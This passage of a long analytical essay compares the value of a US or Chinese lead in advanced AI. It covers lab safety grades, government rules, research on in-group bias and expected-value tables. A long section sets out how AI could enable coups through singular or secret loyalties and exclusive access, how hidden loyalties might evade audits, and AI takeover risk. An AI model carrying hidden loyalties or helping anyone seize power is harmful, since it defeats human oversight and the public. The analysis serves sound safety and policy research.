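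The party's fear of losing power could also make it hurry to build such an AI, because an AI that its leaders believed they controlled would be the best tool for surveillance and censorship they had ever had. The same fear might make them slow to accept that they were losing control of it.

### Safety practice in Chinese and American laboratories

Delaney's claim that American laboratories take more care is easier to test. In July 2026 seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). One of them was Yi Zeng, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing. These are the results for the American and Chinese companies.

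| Company | Country | Overall | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | C+ | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | US | C | C+ | D+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | US | C | C+ | D | B− |
| Meta | US | D+ | D+ | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | D− | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− | F | F | D |
| xAI | US | F | D− | F | D |
| DeepSeek | China | F | F | F | D− |

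The three best American companies scored clearly higher than all three Chinese ones, but xAI scored below both Z.ai and Alibaba, so which company leads matters about as much as which country does. Even the best grade for "existential safety", which covers plans for keeping control of much more powerful systems, is a D+.

The grades probably exaggerate the gap somewhat, because they partly reward companies for publishing what they do, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek filled in the institute's questionnaire. But publishing has some value in itself, because outsiders can't check a secret safety plan. None of the three Chinese companies had published a full safety framework, which sets out the dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The reviewers thought the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected government rules rather than their own efforts, and called the companies'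 reliance on official guidance about existential safety "complete passivity".

However, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their systems became too dangerous, in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) adds that governments have not yet replaced the voluntary system with anything durable. So the American companies' better grades show that they test and disclose more, but not that they would stop developing a dangerous system.

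In the 2025 discussion of Chinese and American AGI, one participant asked where China's safety institutes, worried scientists and company frameworks were. China now has some of these. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a network launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Chinese companies can also register for safety assessments by CAICT, a state research institute, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The clearest difference is still that Chinese companies lack frameworks of their own.

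Tests of the models are less reassuring than either country's institutions. *AI Safety in China*, the newsletter of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that evaluates advanced models, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, Concordia's risk indices had risen severalfold.

### How far each government restrains AI

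China has stricter national AI rules than the United States. Companies there must register their algorithms, carry out safety assessments and label AI-generated content, according to a commentary in Caixin Global, a Chinese news outlet. The American federal government relies on voluntary cooperation, although California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to follow safety frameworks.

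It is less clear that China's rules address the danger in question. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the party's political goals remain central to its plans for AI, and that some of what the party calls safety would seem unsafe in a freer society. Checking that a chatbot says nothing forbidden about politics does not stop an AI from escaping human control. According to the Caixin Global commentary, the rules are effective against misuse and technical failures but less developed for wider problems such as unemployment.

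Chinese institutions discuss loss of control more often than they used to. *AI Safety in China #25* reported in February 2026 that state media had mentioned it after a study session of the top leadership. In September, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged it as a risk. But *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank gave loss of control medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon.

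In November the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) took a similar position. The conference is Chinese-led, and Zeng directed the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who doubts that China is racing for superintelligence. They treat crime, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing concerns, and say that the conditions for a catastrophe are still poorly understood. They still recommend testing for dangerous abilities before release, setting limits in advance and keeping the ability to shut systems down. The advice is sensible but does not bind the Chinese government.

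In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5, a leading model, within days of its release, using export-control powers and citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. The order weakens the claim that only Beijing would be willing to step in, because it shows that a government with few standing rules can act quickly. It does not show that Washington would act against loss of control in particular.

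President Trump and President Xi agreed in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), a collection from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Xiao Qian writes that experts from both countries have been discussing loss of control for years and share many of the same fears. Xiao blames Washington's language of "winning the AI race" for making cooperation harder. Sun Chenghao expects problems of trust and verification to limit cooperation on military matters. Neither gives an example of China holding back an AI system for safety reasons, so their essays are better evidence of what Chinese experts want than of what the Chinese Communist Party would do.

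### Which disagreements would change the ranking

In niplav's model, an American lead after a race is worth 0.855 and a Chinese lead 0.64. If Chinese laboratories were as safe as American ones, the Chinese figure would rise only to 0.72. If instead the CCP governed generously enough to make its future worth as much as the American one, but its laboratories were no safer, the figure would be 0.76. An American lead would still be worth more after either change alone, and the two leads would be worth the same after both.

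Safety matters much more to the ranking if the danger is high everywhere. The next table keeps the American future at 0.95 and shows how low China's loss-of-control risk would have to be for a Chinese lead to be better.

| American risk | Chinese future worth 0.90 | Worth 0.80 | Worth 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | impossible | impossible |
| 20% | 16% | 5% | impossible |
| 40% | 37% | 29% | impossible |
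| 60% | 58% | 53% | 5% |

If the American risk is 10%, a Chinese-led future worth 0.80 has the lower expected value even if China eliminates its own risk. If the American risk is 60%, which is close to niplav's estimate of the overall risk, China would only have to be about 7 percentage points safer to make up the difference. The argument from the party's fear of losing power is therefore much stronger for people who expect humans to lose control, which is the case the LessWrong writer had in mind. It still needs evidence that Beijing would step in, because the 2026 grades provide no evidence that Chinese laboratories are safer by themselves.

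Evidence could in principle settle some of these disputes, such as whether warnings reach China's leaders and whether the party would share its wealth or relax its grip. More evidence would not settle whether democracy is worth having for its own sake, how to weigh a small chance of immense suffering, or how much better an excellent future is than a comfortable one. Someone who thinks an excellent future is enormously better, and that only a free society is likely to reach it, could put the Chinese future at 0.40 or lower. They would then prefer an American lead at almost any plausible level of risk.

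Even if an American lead would be better than a Chinese one, that alone does not justify a race. Arepo wanted people to consider that the Chinese government may be worse for welfare than most democracies, and that the harm from raising tensions to beat it may still be far greater. In the example of stagnant and excellent futures, an American lead is better under both sets of values. But if a stagnant future is worth 0.8, a policy that raises America's chance of leading from 60% to 70% does more harm than good once it increases the risk of losing control of AI by about half a percentage point. If a stagnant future is worth 0.1, the same policy could add nearly 6 points of risk and still be worthwhile.

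## Experiments and surveys on favouring one's own country

Delaney's question about loyalty to a familiar country concerns in-group bias, the tendency to judge one's own country, company or circle more favourably than the evidence warrants. Psychologists have studied it since the Cold War, usually by testing whether people judge the same conduct differently depending on who does it.

### The same act by two countries

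In a 1965 study by the psychologist Stuart Oskamp, American university students judged similar or identical actions by the United States and the Soviet Union, and applied a double standard in favour of their own country. Oskamp and Hartry (1968), in *A factor-analytic study of the double standard*, collected the opinions of 320 first-year students on 50 such actions and looked at which opinions went together. For both countries, the largest cluster consisted of warlike or hostile acts. The smaller clusters hardly overlapped between the two countries, which suggests that the country's name changed what an action meant to the students as well as how much they liked it.

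A later test reused some of Oskamp's statements with American and French-Canadian students. According to *U.S. and Canadian Attitudes Toward International Interactions* (1992), both groups had a double standard, but the Americans' was stronger. Gender, education and party mostly made no difference. Canada was an American ally, so the results don't show what people with no side in the conflict would have thought.

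*Ingroup biases and the US-Soviet conflict*, a thesis based on a survey of adults at an American community college, found that people who interpreted Soviet actions more negatively were also more supportive of higher defence spending and of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned missile shield. A survey can't show which came first, because someone who already wanted the shield may have interpreted Soviet actions harshly to justify it.

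In 1960 the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who was born in Moscow and spoke Russian, visited the Soviet Union and talked to ordinary people. He reported that their picture of the United States was close to a mirror image of the American picture of the Soviet Union. Each side thought that the other was the aggressor, that its government deceived its own people and that it couldn't be trusted. His evidence came from informal conversations in a country where people had reason to be careful about what they said. The mirror image also doesn't prove that both sides were wrong, since two people can accuse each other of lying and one of them can be right.

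### A peace plan under two names

Two real actions are never identical, because the circumstances differ. Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) avoided this problem in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* by using a single text. Israeli Jews rated an actual peace plan written by Israelis lower when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians than when they attributed it to Israel's government. In another of their studies, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both thought less of a Palestinian plan when they believed the other side had proposed it.

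Political views also affected how people judged a proposal. When Maoz and colleagues attributed one to the dovish Israeli government of the time, Arabs and Jewish hawks saw it as relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, but Jewish doves did not. It seems the hawks could see their own country's government as an opponent.

More recent experiments on moral judgment have had mixed results. An influential 2007 study found that people forgive a wrong more readily when a member of their own group commits it. *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"* repeated the test with 610 Americans in arbitrary groups and with 606 Democrats and Republicans. It did not reproduce that result, although people favoured their own side in the arbitrary groups and were harsher on the other party in the political groups. Six other experiments, in France and the United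 States, found almost no difference in how people judged insiders and outsiders who broke a group's norms. In-group bias is therefore common but not universal, and its size in one setting is a poor predictor of its size in another.

### Whom people trust with AI

The best international data on AI measure trust in regulators. For *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025), Pew Research Center surveyed people in 25 countries in the first half of 2025, including 28,333 outside the United States, according to IT-Online. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), a chapter of the same study, reports how much people trust their own countries to do so.

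| Regulator | Median share across 25 countries that trusts it | Share of Americans who trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Own country | 55% | 44% |
| European Union | 53% | 43% |
| United States | 37% | 44% |
| China | 27% | 13% |

Americans trust their own government less than people in most countries trust theirs. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* uses a different survey and puts American trust even lower, at 31%, the lowest of any country surveyed. Americans are unusual in how little they trust China. Their trust in their own country is 31 points higher than their trust in China, while the two medians are only 10 points apart. If this gap reflects bias, it is mostly bias against the rival, as in the experiment with Democrats and Republicans.

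People are also more likely to trust a country to regulate AI if they like that country in general. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trust it to regulate AI, against 12% of those with an unfavourable view. For China the figures are 55% and 21%. Few of these people can have studied either country's AI rules, so most are probably answering from an overall impression. That impression may still be partly based on how each government behaves.

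Public First, a consultancy, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries and found that they trusted AI models from their own country most, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*.

### Surveys inside China

Chinese opinion of the United States looks much like what Bronfenbrenner described. The Carter Center's *Threat and Opportunity* reports that the Chinese public saw the United States as both a threat to national security and a possible partner, based on a survey of 2,506 people completed in January 2026. In the *2025 Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), a survey by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, respondents believed that Washington was trying to contain China's development but still supported trade with the United States.

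Chinese people are also confident in their own country. *Chinese public is divided over whether to seek global dominance* (OPB, 2025) reports that 97% of respondents thought China's position in the world was at least somewhat strong, though they disagreed about whether it should dominate or share leadership. People in an authoritarian country may hesitate to criticise it to a pollster, so the survey probably overstates their confidence somewhat.

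*How do elite Chinese students feel about the risks of AI* found that 60.7% of the students surveyed thought AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated. About a quarter thought it would be safe whether or not they cooperated. These students may become influential, but they don't represent the Chinese public or the Communist Party.

### Experiments on support for a race

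If fear of China makes people accept more risk, a message about China should change their survey answers. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, an early experiment, gave groups of Americans different messages about an arms race and then asked about military AI and cooperation with China. Most of the messages had little effect, but one warning about the risks of an arms race led to a 27% drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI.

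Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a much larger experiment, run in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries. Participants chose between pairs of invented regulatory proposals whose features varied at random. Putting safety before innovation made participants 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal. Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety. Chinese participants also favoured safety, but the effect was weak enough that it could have been chance.

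People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international to national regulation. People in China preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. In-group bias could explain this difference, but so could self-interest, because China and the United States, as the two leading countries, would give up the most under international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs cared less about putting safety first. Officials and executives come largely from this group, so the people in charge may be less cautious than the public.

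Results are less consistent in polls that mention China directly. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a September poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports an April poll in which a majority preferred stricter rules even if that meant losing the American lead. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that, when people rated priorities separately, about 8 in 10 Americans called human control of AI very or extremely important for the government, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China.

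*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries and found, unexpectedly, that those who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military uses.

None of these experiments described the same AI programme to all participants and told half that it was American and half that it was Chinese. That design would be the closest equivalent to the peace-plan study, and it would measure in-group bias about AI much more directly than a question about trust.

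### Where bias enters the calculation

Bias can affect the rival's chance of leading, its loss-of-control risk and the value of its future.

Americans often seem to raise their estimate of the rival's *chance of leading*, although favouring one's own country might be expected to lower it. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 36% of Americans said in June 2026 that China was more advanced in AI, and only 12% said the United States was. In the Public First poll, according to Futurism, 51% of Americans put their own country ahead, so the wording of the question must matter a good deal. Given the American advantage in computing power and models, the 36% in Pew's survey seem to have overestimated the rival, as Americans did in the missile gap.

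Such an overestimate can make racing look better than it is. Suppose that A has a 60% chance of leading if it races and actually has a 50% chance if it holds back. If the future is worth 0.8 when A leads and 0.6 when B leads, racing gains 0.02. But if A, fearing B, believes its chance after holding back is only 30%, racing seems to gain 0.06, and the added risk it could justify rises from 2.8 to 8.3 percentage points.

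Analysts may overestimate the *loss-of-control risk* of a future led by another country because they assume that foreigners are careless. If both countries run a 10% risk but A's analysts put B's at 20%, the expected value they calculate for a future led by B falls from 0.54 to 0.48. Evidence can partly correct this. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects warnings from Chinese experts, including one that AI could eventually replace humankind and cause its extinction, so an analyst can't assume that nobody in China has noticed the danger. But a survey reported in Semafor's *China's trust of AI is higher than the US'* (2025) found that 54% of people in China embrace greater use of AI, against 17% in the United States. That enthusiasm might make it harder for China to slow down.

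The *value of the rival's future* is the easiest estimate to distort because nobody can check it. OpenAI's founders had the same difficulty when they didn't trust one another to lead.

### The worked example with biased values

Suppose that A's supporters in the original example overrated their own future by 0.05, at 0.8, and underrated B's by 0.05, at 0.6. With the corrected values of 0.75 and 0.65, raising A's chance of leading from 60% to 70% increases the expected value from 0.71 to 0.72. This gain of 0.01 is half the original 0.02. An added loss-of-control risk of about 1.4 percentage points would cancel it, compared with 2.7 points in the original example.

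| Bias in each value | A's future | B's future | Gain from the push | Added risk that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 2.7 points |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 1.4 points |
| 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 points |
| 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.75 | −0.01 | none needed |

The 0.05 is an illustration, since no experiment has measured bias on this scale. It has a large effect here because the two futures started with similar values. For someone who values A's future at 0.8 and B's at 0, the same correction lowers the gain only from 0.08 to 0.07, and the break-even from about 14 points to 13. However, valuing B's future at 0 may itself reflect a much larger bias.

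Errors in different inputs can also add up. Suppose A's supporters misjudge both values by 0.05 and put B's loss-of-control risk at 20% when the risk is 10% for both countries. An American-style lead then seems 0.24 better than the rival's, when the real difference is 0.09. Independent errors would sometimes cancel, but these probably all come from a low opinion of the rival, as when the US Air Force inferred the number of Soviet missiles from Soviet aims.

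### Ways to correct for it

One way to correct for this bias is to swap the countries' names. An American could ask whether they would have called the order suspending Anthropic's Fable 5 caution or arbitrary power if Beijing had given it to a Chinese company. An organisation with enough readers could measure the effect by giving each version to half of them. If the same description scored 0.7 when it named the reader's own country and 0.6 when it named the rival, moving both scores to the midpoint of 0.65 would give the 0.05 corrections used above.

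Swapping country names works best for judging single actions. A description of a whole political system reveals the country even without its name, and removing every identifying detail, such as elections or one-party rule, removes much of the evidence. Swapping names also can't correct mistaken beliefs about the facts.

People from third countries have less reason to favour either side. In 2025 they trusted the United States somewhat more than China to regulate AI, which supports the direction of the American preference but suggests that its size is exaggerated. Their opinions change with events. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 42,151 adults between February and May 2026, a period in which the United States and Israel launched a war against Iran. It found that the gap between the two governments' reputations for respecting personal freedoms had narrowed because the American one had fallen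 sharply. More people had a favourable view of China than of the United States in 25 of 36 countries and territories, and the reverse was true in only six, according to Michigan Public (2026).

How a government uses its power is evidence about how it would use more power. But a ranking that can reverse within about a year is a weak basis for valuing a future that might last for centuries. Foreigners also have their own interests, as allies, customers or neighbours of one of the two powers.

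Asking an AI model instead of a person does not avoid national bias. *Echoes of Power* (2025) asked the American ChatGPT and the Chinese DeepSeek 50 questions on geopolitics, and found that each leaned towards its home country's perspective.

A strategist can also write down what will count as evidence of a careful laboratory or a decent government before looking at either country. The Future of Life Institute did something like this when it graded American and Chinese companies on the same list. But bias can enter through the choice of criteria. Giving credit for published safety plans favours American companies, while giving credit for compulsory registration favours Chinese ones. Asking a critic of each country to propose half of the list would help, although the two critics would still have to agree on how much each item counts.

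### When the preference rests on evidence

Someone who prefers their own country may be right to. An American can prefer elections and a free press after comparing how governments with and without them have behaved, and would then prefer them in any country. Even distrusting a proposal because a rival made it can be reasonable. *Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements* (2010) calls this "not necessarily irrational", because when a plan's value is unclear, an opponent's support for it is evidence of whom it would benefit. Participants in the peace-plan study may therefore have been reasoning sensibly from the false label they were given.

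The same defence applies to Oskamp's students, who could have thought that a missile base means something different when its owner wants to conquer its neighbours. But this defence fails if they inferred the owner's aims from earlier actions that they had judged by the same double standard. A preference is better supported if it is based on facts that the other side also accepts, and if its holder can name evidence that would weaken it.

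People can also overcorrect for favouring their own country. Baroch (1982), in *The Mirror-Image Fallacy*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, criticised Americans for swinging between hostility to the Soviet Union and unrealistic hopes, including the "myth" of the 1960s that the two systems were converging. Some people also start with a bias against their own government. In Pew's 2025 survey, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States, then under a Republican president, to regulate AI. Lowering the American value by 0.05 for everyone would therefore make some people's estimates worse.

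In the worked example, correcting for a bias that isn't there does about as much harm as failing to correct for a real one. If the original values of 0.8 and 0.6 are right, a push that adds 2 points of loss-of-control risk raises expected value by about 0.005, and an unnecessary correction would lose that gain. If 0.75 and 0.65 are right, the same push lowers expected value by about 0.004. Someone choosing between these two pairs of values should therefore refuse the push only if they think there is at least a 54% chance that they are biased by this much.

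## An American lead that ends in a seizure of power

Even an unbiased estimate of an American-led future depends on who in America would control the AI. Anthropic and others have argued that democracies should lead in AI, which assumes that the winner remains a democracy. But a president, a general or the head of a company might use the AI to take power and keep it.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the most thorough study of this danger. It is about AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons design and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. Davidson and his co-authors thought that the AI of 2025 was far too weak to add much to the risk.

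### Why coups have needed people

In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, Davidson draws on a book by Naunihal Singh to explain ordinary military coups. Soldiers don't want to fight each other, and they want to be on the winning side, so plotters try to convince everyone that the coup has already succeeded, for instance by seizing the radio station and announcing it. A small part of the army can succeed if the rest don't know what their colleagues think.

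The same reasoning deters coups in established democracies. Soldiers there are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, so almost nobody attempts one. Elected leaders who remove the checks on their power one at a time, as happened in Venezuela, also need officials, police and supporters to go along.

Forethought describes three ways in which AI could remove this need for other people:

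- *Singular loyalty*: leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them.
- *Secret loyalty*: the people who build an AI system could make it serve them while it appears to serve the government or army that uses it.
- *Exclusive access*: a few people could have much better AI than everyone else to help them plan, persuade and hack.

A long democratic history offers less protection against a coup once machines carry out orders, because a machine refuses an unlawful order only if somebody has designed it to. The American president is commander-in-chief and could argue that military AI ought to follow presidential orders. Davidson thinks such obedience would go against the purpose of the Constitution, but isn't confident that the text forbids it. The president's argument would be hardest to resist during a confrontation with a rival, when the armed forces want new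 weapons quickly. A race with China could therefore make a coup in the United States more likely.

Davidson said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that a country would no longer need healthy and empowered citizens to compete, and that democracy has been the exception in history. Hadshar has since warned, in a podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, that a small elite could also gain control gradually, without a coup.

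### How likely a seizure is

Davidson told AXRP that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was about 10%, but called the number "very made up". He reasoned that a few people will probably control very powerful AI, but that somebody must also decide to do something outrageous and then succeed, and he gave each of these steps perhaps a 40% chance. He then wondered whether the figure should be higher, since either a company or a president might try. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* gives his estimate as 10% over the next 30 years.

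Some of the best objections concern secret loyalties. A company would have to hide one from its own staff, outside auditors and any better tests run on a stored copy years later. It would also have to spread the loyalty through hundreds of different military systems. Davidson accepts that this might be impossible. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, argues that defenders have structural advantages but still have work to do. A president who openly demanded obedient machines would not face these technical problems.

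Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised the further objection that anyone who can build an AI with hidden loyalties should worry that it has loyalties hidden from them too. If they used it to take power, the AI could end up with that power. Davidson replied that a company might trust its own private tests, and that companies may already be deploying AI widely despite this worry. But he agreed that it would make a cautious company hesitate.

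Exclusive access is the least speculative of the three dangers. In 2026 Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous for general release and gave it to selected organisations so they could repair their defences first. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* calls this sensible, but points out that one private company decided who could protect themselves. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* concludes from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon that there is no predictable balance of power between AI companies and the American state. Neither case involved an attempt to seize power.

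### A forecast of government control

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports on a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. They estimated the chance that the government, rather than a private company, would lead the project that builds the first AI system to make AI research ten times faster. They assumed that somebody in the United States would build this system by the end of 2035.

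| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Government-led project of any kind | 34% |
| – Several laboratories under government coordination | 14% |
| – One private contractor | 9% |
| – A government laboratory | 4% |
| – A company nationalised during the project | 4% |
| – A company legally compelled to build it | 3% |
| Military or intelligence control, if the project is government-led | 46% |

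The average uncertainty range around the 34% was 11% to 61%. Each participant gave a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer of a perfectly rational forecaster with all the available information, so the range reflects how much they thought they might be missing. The experts' average estimate was 40% and the forecasters' was 28%. Few participants changed their minds during three hours of discussion.

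Past cases did not settle the matter either. Among the 35 American innovations the organisers had collected, the government had led 78% of the very expensive projects but only 23% of the advances in AI. Giving every type of innovation equal weight produced an estimate of 59%, so the estimate depends heavily on which past cases resemble AI.

A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when training started and stopped and also acquired the finished system. Taking over a company's system a week after completion would not count, so the chance that the government controls such a system at some point is probably higher than 34%.

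Multiplying 34% by 46% gives a chance of about 16% that the armed forces or an intelligence agency controls the first such system. That control could be lawful, like American agencies' control of nuclear weapons, so 16% is not the chance of a coup. A coup is also possible in the 66% of cases where company executives control the system, because they have few checks on their power.

A government project could make a seizure more or less likely, depending on its design. Forethought warns that if there were a single national project, there might be nobody outside it with the skill to check its systems for hidden loyalties. But Davidson told AXRP that a carefully designed national project could be safer than the present arrangement, because AI companies now face so few constraints. He thought several regulated projects would probably be safer still.

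### How a seizure changes the comparison

The value of an American-led future can include this risk. Let *c* be the chance that somebody seizes power after the United States takes the lead:

$$V_{US} = (1 - c) \times V_{accountable} + c \times V_{seized}$$

Suppose the future is worth 0.95 if power stays accountable, which was niplav's figure for an American lead, and 0.2 if somebody seizes it. The rival's future is worth 0.6, as in the original worked example. With no risk of a seizure (*c* = 0), the American advantage is 0.35. At Davidson's 10%, the advantage is still 0.275. If *c* is 20%, the American future is worth 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.80, and the advantage falls to 0.20. The advantage disappears when *c* reaches about 47%.

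The 0.2 is as uncertain as *c*. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson argues that people willing to seize power are more likely than others to be self-obsessed and ruthless, and that some might be vengeful or sadistic. He also thinks, much as Delaney does about the CCP, that a secure ruler might behave better. Overall, he leans towards thinking that rule by such a person would be worse than rule by AI. With loss of control at 0, that would make the value of a seizure negative. A commenter on the paper recalled that several people had considered the question before and reached the opposite conclusion.

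| Value if somebody seizes power | American advantage at *c* = 10% | At *c* = 20% | *c* that removes the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 78% |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 47% |
| 0 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 37% |
| −1 | 0.16 | −0.04 | 18% |

Someone who expects a usurper to govern tolerably can almost ignore the risk. But if *c* is 20%, anyone who fears deliberate cruelty on a vast scale should prefer the rival, provided the rival's future is worth 0.6 and carries no danger of such cruelty.

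The risk of a seizure of power also weakens the case for a race. Without it, raising the American chance of leading from 60% to 70% adds 0.035 to the expected value, and about 4.1 points of added loss-of-control risk would cancel the gain. With *c* at 20%, the gain is 0.02, and 2.7 points would cancel it. These calculations assume that the push leaves *c* unchanged. If secrecy or hurried military use during the push raises *c* from 20% to just under 24%, that cancels the gain even with no added risk of losing control.

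### The same risk in China

A fair comparison would also count this risk for America's rivals. Davidson thinks the risk is very large in China and Russia, because their leaders have already removed many of the checks that a leader in a democracy would have to overcome. In China, AI might just make the existing system permanent, but it could also free one person from needing the party, and that person's rule could be much worse than the party's is now.

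Suppose that a Chinese-led future is worth 0.6 under something like the present system and 0.2 if one person or a small group seizes complete control. If the chance of a seizure is 20% in both countries, the Chinese future is worth 0.52 and the American advantage is 0.28. If the chance is 40% in China and 20% in the United States, the advantage is 0.36, about what it was before counting either country's risk. The American chance would then have to reach 68% to eliminate the advantage.

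If a seizure of power is equally likely and equally bad in both countries, the risk shrinks the American advantage but can't reverse it. The ranking changes only if a seizure is more likely or worse in the United States.

China could also become freer. If it had a 20% chance of reforming into something worth 0.85 and a 30% chance of a seizure, its future would be worth 0.53. If an analyst's 0.6 for China already accounts for better and worse leaders, the analyst shouldn't adjust for them again, and the same applies to the 0.95 for America.

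A seizure of power in the United States would matter a great deal to people elsewhere. Davidson thinks a democratic United States would probably not try to dominate everyone else, because many of its powerful groups value trade and allies, and its companies would compete to sell AI abroad at low prices. A dictator could stop that competition and charge other countries as much as they could pay. Allies who hope to benefit from an American lead are therefore relying on American institutions to survive that lead.

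### Whether the ruler matters more than the country

*Beating China to ASI* (2025), a blog essay about artificial superintelligence, argues that if one person ends up in control, the differences between possible rulers of the same country are "dramatically larger" than the difference between the countries. According to the essay, the most important factor is whether that person is a psychopath, and the current leaders of China, the United States and OpenAI offer little reassurance on this point. It argues that most rulers who are not psychopaths would probably use near-absolute power mainly to help people.

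The essay also covers futures in which power is less concentrated. If advertising money comes to decide American elections, a Chinese lead would be slightly better, according to the essay. An American lead would be clearly better mainly if governments carry on much as they are, which the essay describes as the least likely case. Overall, it slightly favors the United States, assuming the AI reliably obeys at least one human.

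The claim about rulers is plausible, but it rests on impressions of a few famous people. It also doesn't make the average difference irrelevant. Suppose the value of a future under a single American ruler could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, and under a Chinese one anywhere from 0 to 0.8, with every value equally likely. The Chinese ruler would turn out better about 38% of the time, but the American ruler would still be better by 0.1 on average.

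For anyone who can influence who takes power, large differences between rulers matter more than the difference between countries. In this example, replacing an American ruler worth 0.3 with one worth 0.7 gains four times as much as changing the country. Large differences between rulers also make the national averages hard to estimate, because a country has few leaders at a time and the next one may be very different.

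The comparison of rulers applies only after somebody has seized power. Institutions affect how likely a seizure is, and this may be the more important difference between the two countries. Someone could accept everything the essay says about personalities and still prefer the United States because it has courts, elections and soldiers who would refuse to help.

### Safeguards that help whoever leads

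Forethought recommends that AI systems obey the law and refuse to help anyone give another system a hidden loyalty. Independent auditors should look for such loyalties, and security rules should apply even to a company's most senior executives. Armed forces should buy AI from several independent developers, and no single person should command enough machines to stage a coup. Companies should share their best systems, or at least the ability to monitor their use, with several groups, including the legislature and the main political parties.

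Davidson and his co-authors admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but they still expect them to help, partly because many people would seize power only if it were easy. They also hope that contracts can limit what a government does with AI, since a government can't change a supplier's terms on its own. The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic suggests contracts are a weak safeguard. Toda Peace Institute's *When the Guardrails Come Off* argues that accountability is already under strain when a company can lose federal contracts for keeping its safeguards. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* adds that government contracts often forbid a supplier to keep any data, so the supplier may not know how its systems are used.

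Law-abiding AI could also make a country too rigid. Filan pointed out that American independence was illegal, and that a bad government can write the laws. Davidson agreed that AI might prevent useful change if it always enforced the law. One remedy he suggested was for AI to predict how judges acting in good faith would settle a dispute, because AI that simply obeyed the judges would let them stage a coup.

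Another objection is that some safeguards against a coup might make it easier for AI to take over. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *AI-enabled coups* accepted that this needs care, especially for anyone who thinks a human seizure is only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. With the values used above, a safeguard that cuts *c* from 20% to 10% in an American-led future is worth having unless it adds more than about 8.6 percentage points to the risk of losing control to AI. If a human seizure is only a tenth as bad as that loss of control, the limit is about 1 point.

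Independent audits avoid most of this conflict, because the same inspection can find both planted loyalties and unintended dangerous goals. They would also be useful in China, where the party has its own reasons to fear an AI that secretly serves a company, a foreign government or a party faction. Chinese leaders below the top one would also benefit from a rule that no single person commands the AI systems. Sharing systems with opposition parties is possible only in countries that have such parties. Rival states in a joint project could audit each other's work, which would make it harder for either side's leaders to take control of the project.

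Reducing the chance of a seizure of power in the United States from 20% to 10% would raise the value of an American-led future by 0.075. If the United States has a 60% chance of leading, that adds 0.045 to the expected value, while raising its chance of leading by ten points adds only 0.02. China also has much less reason to respond to American audits than to an American race for the lead.

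## Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 and its later call to slow down

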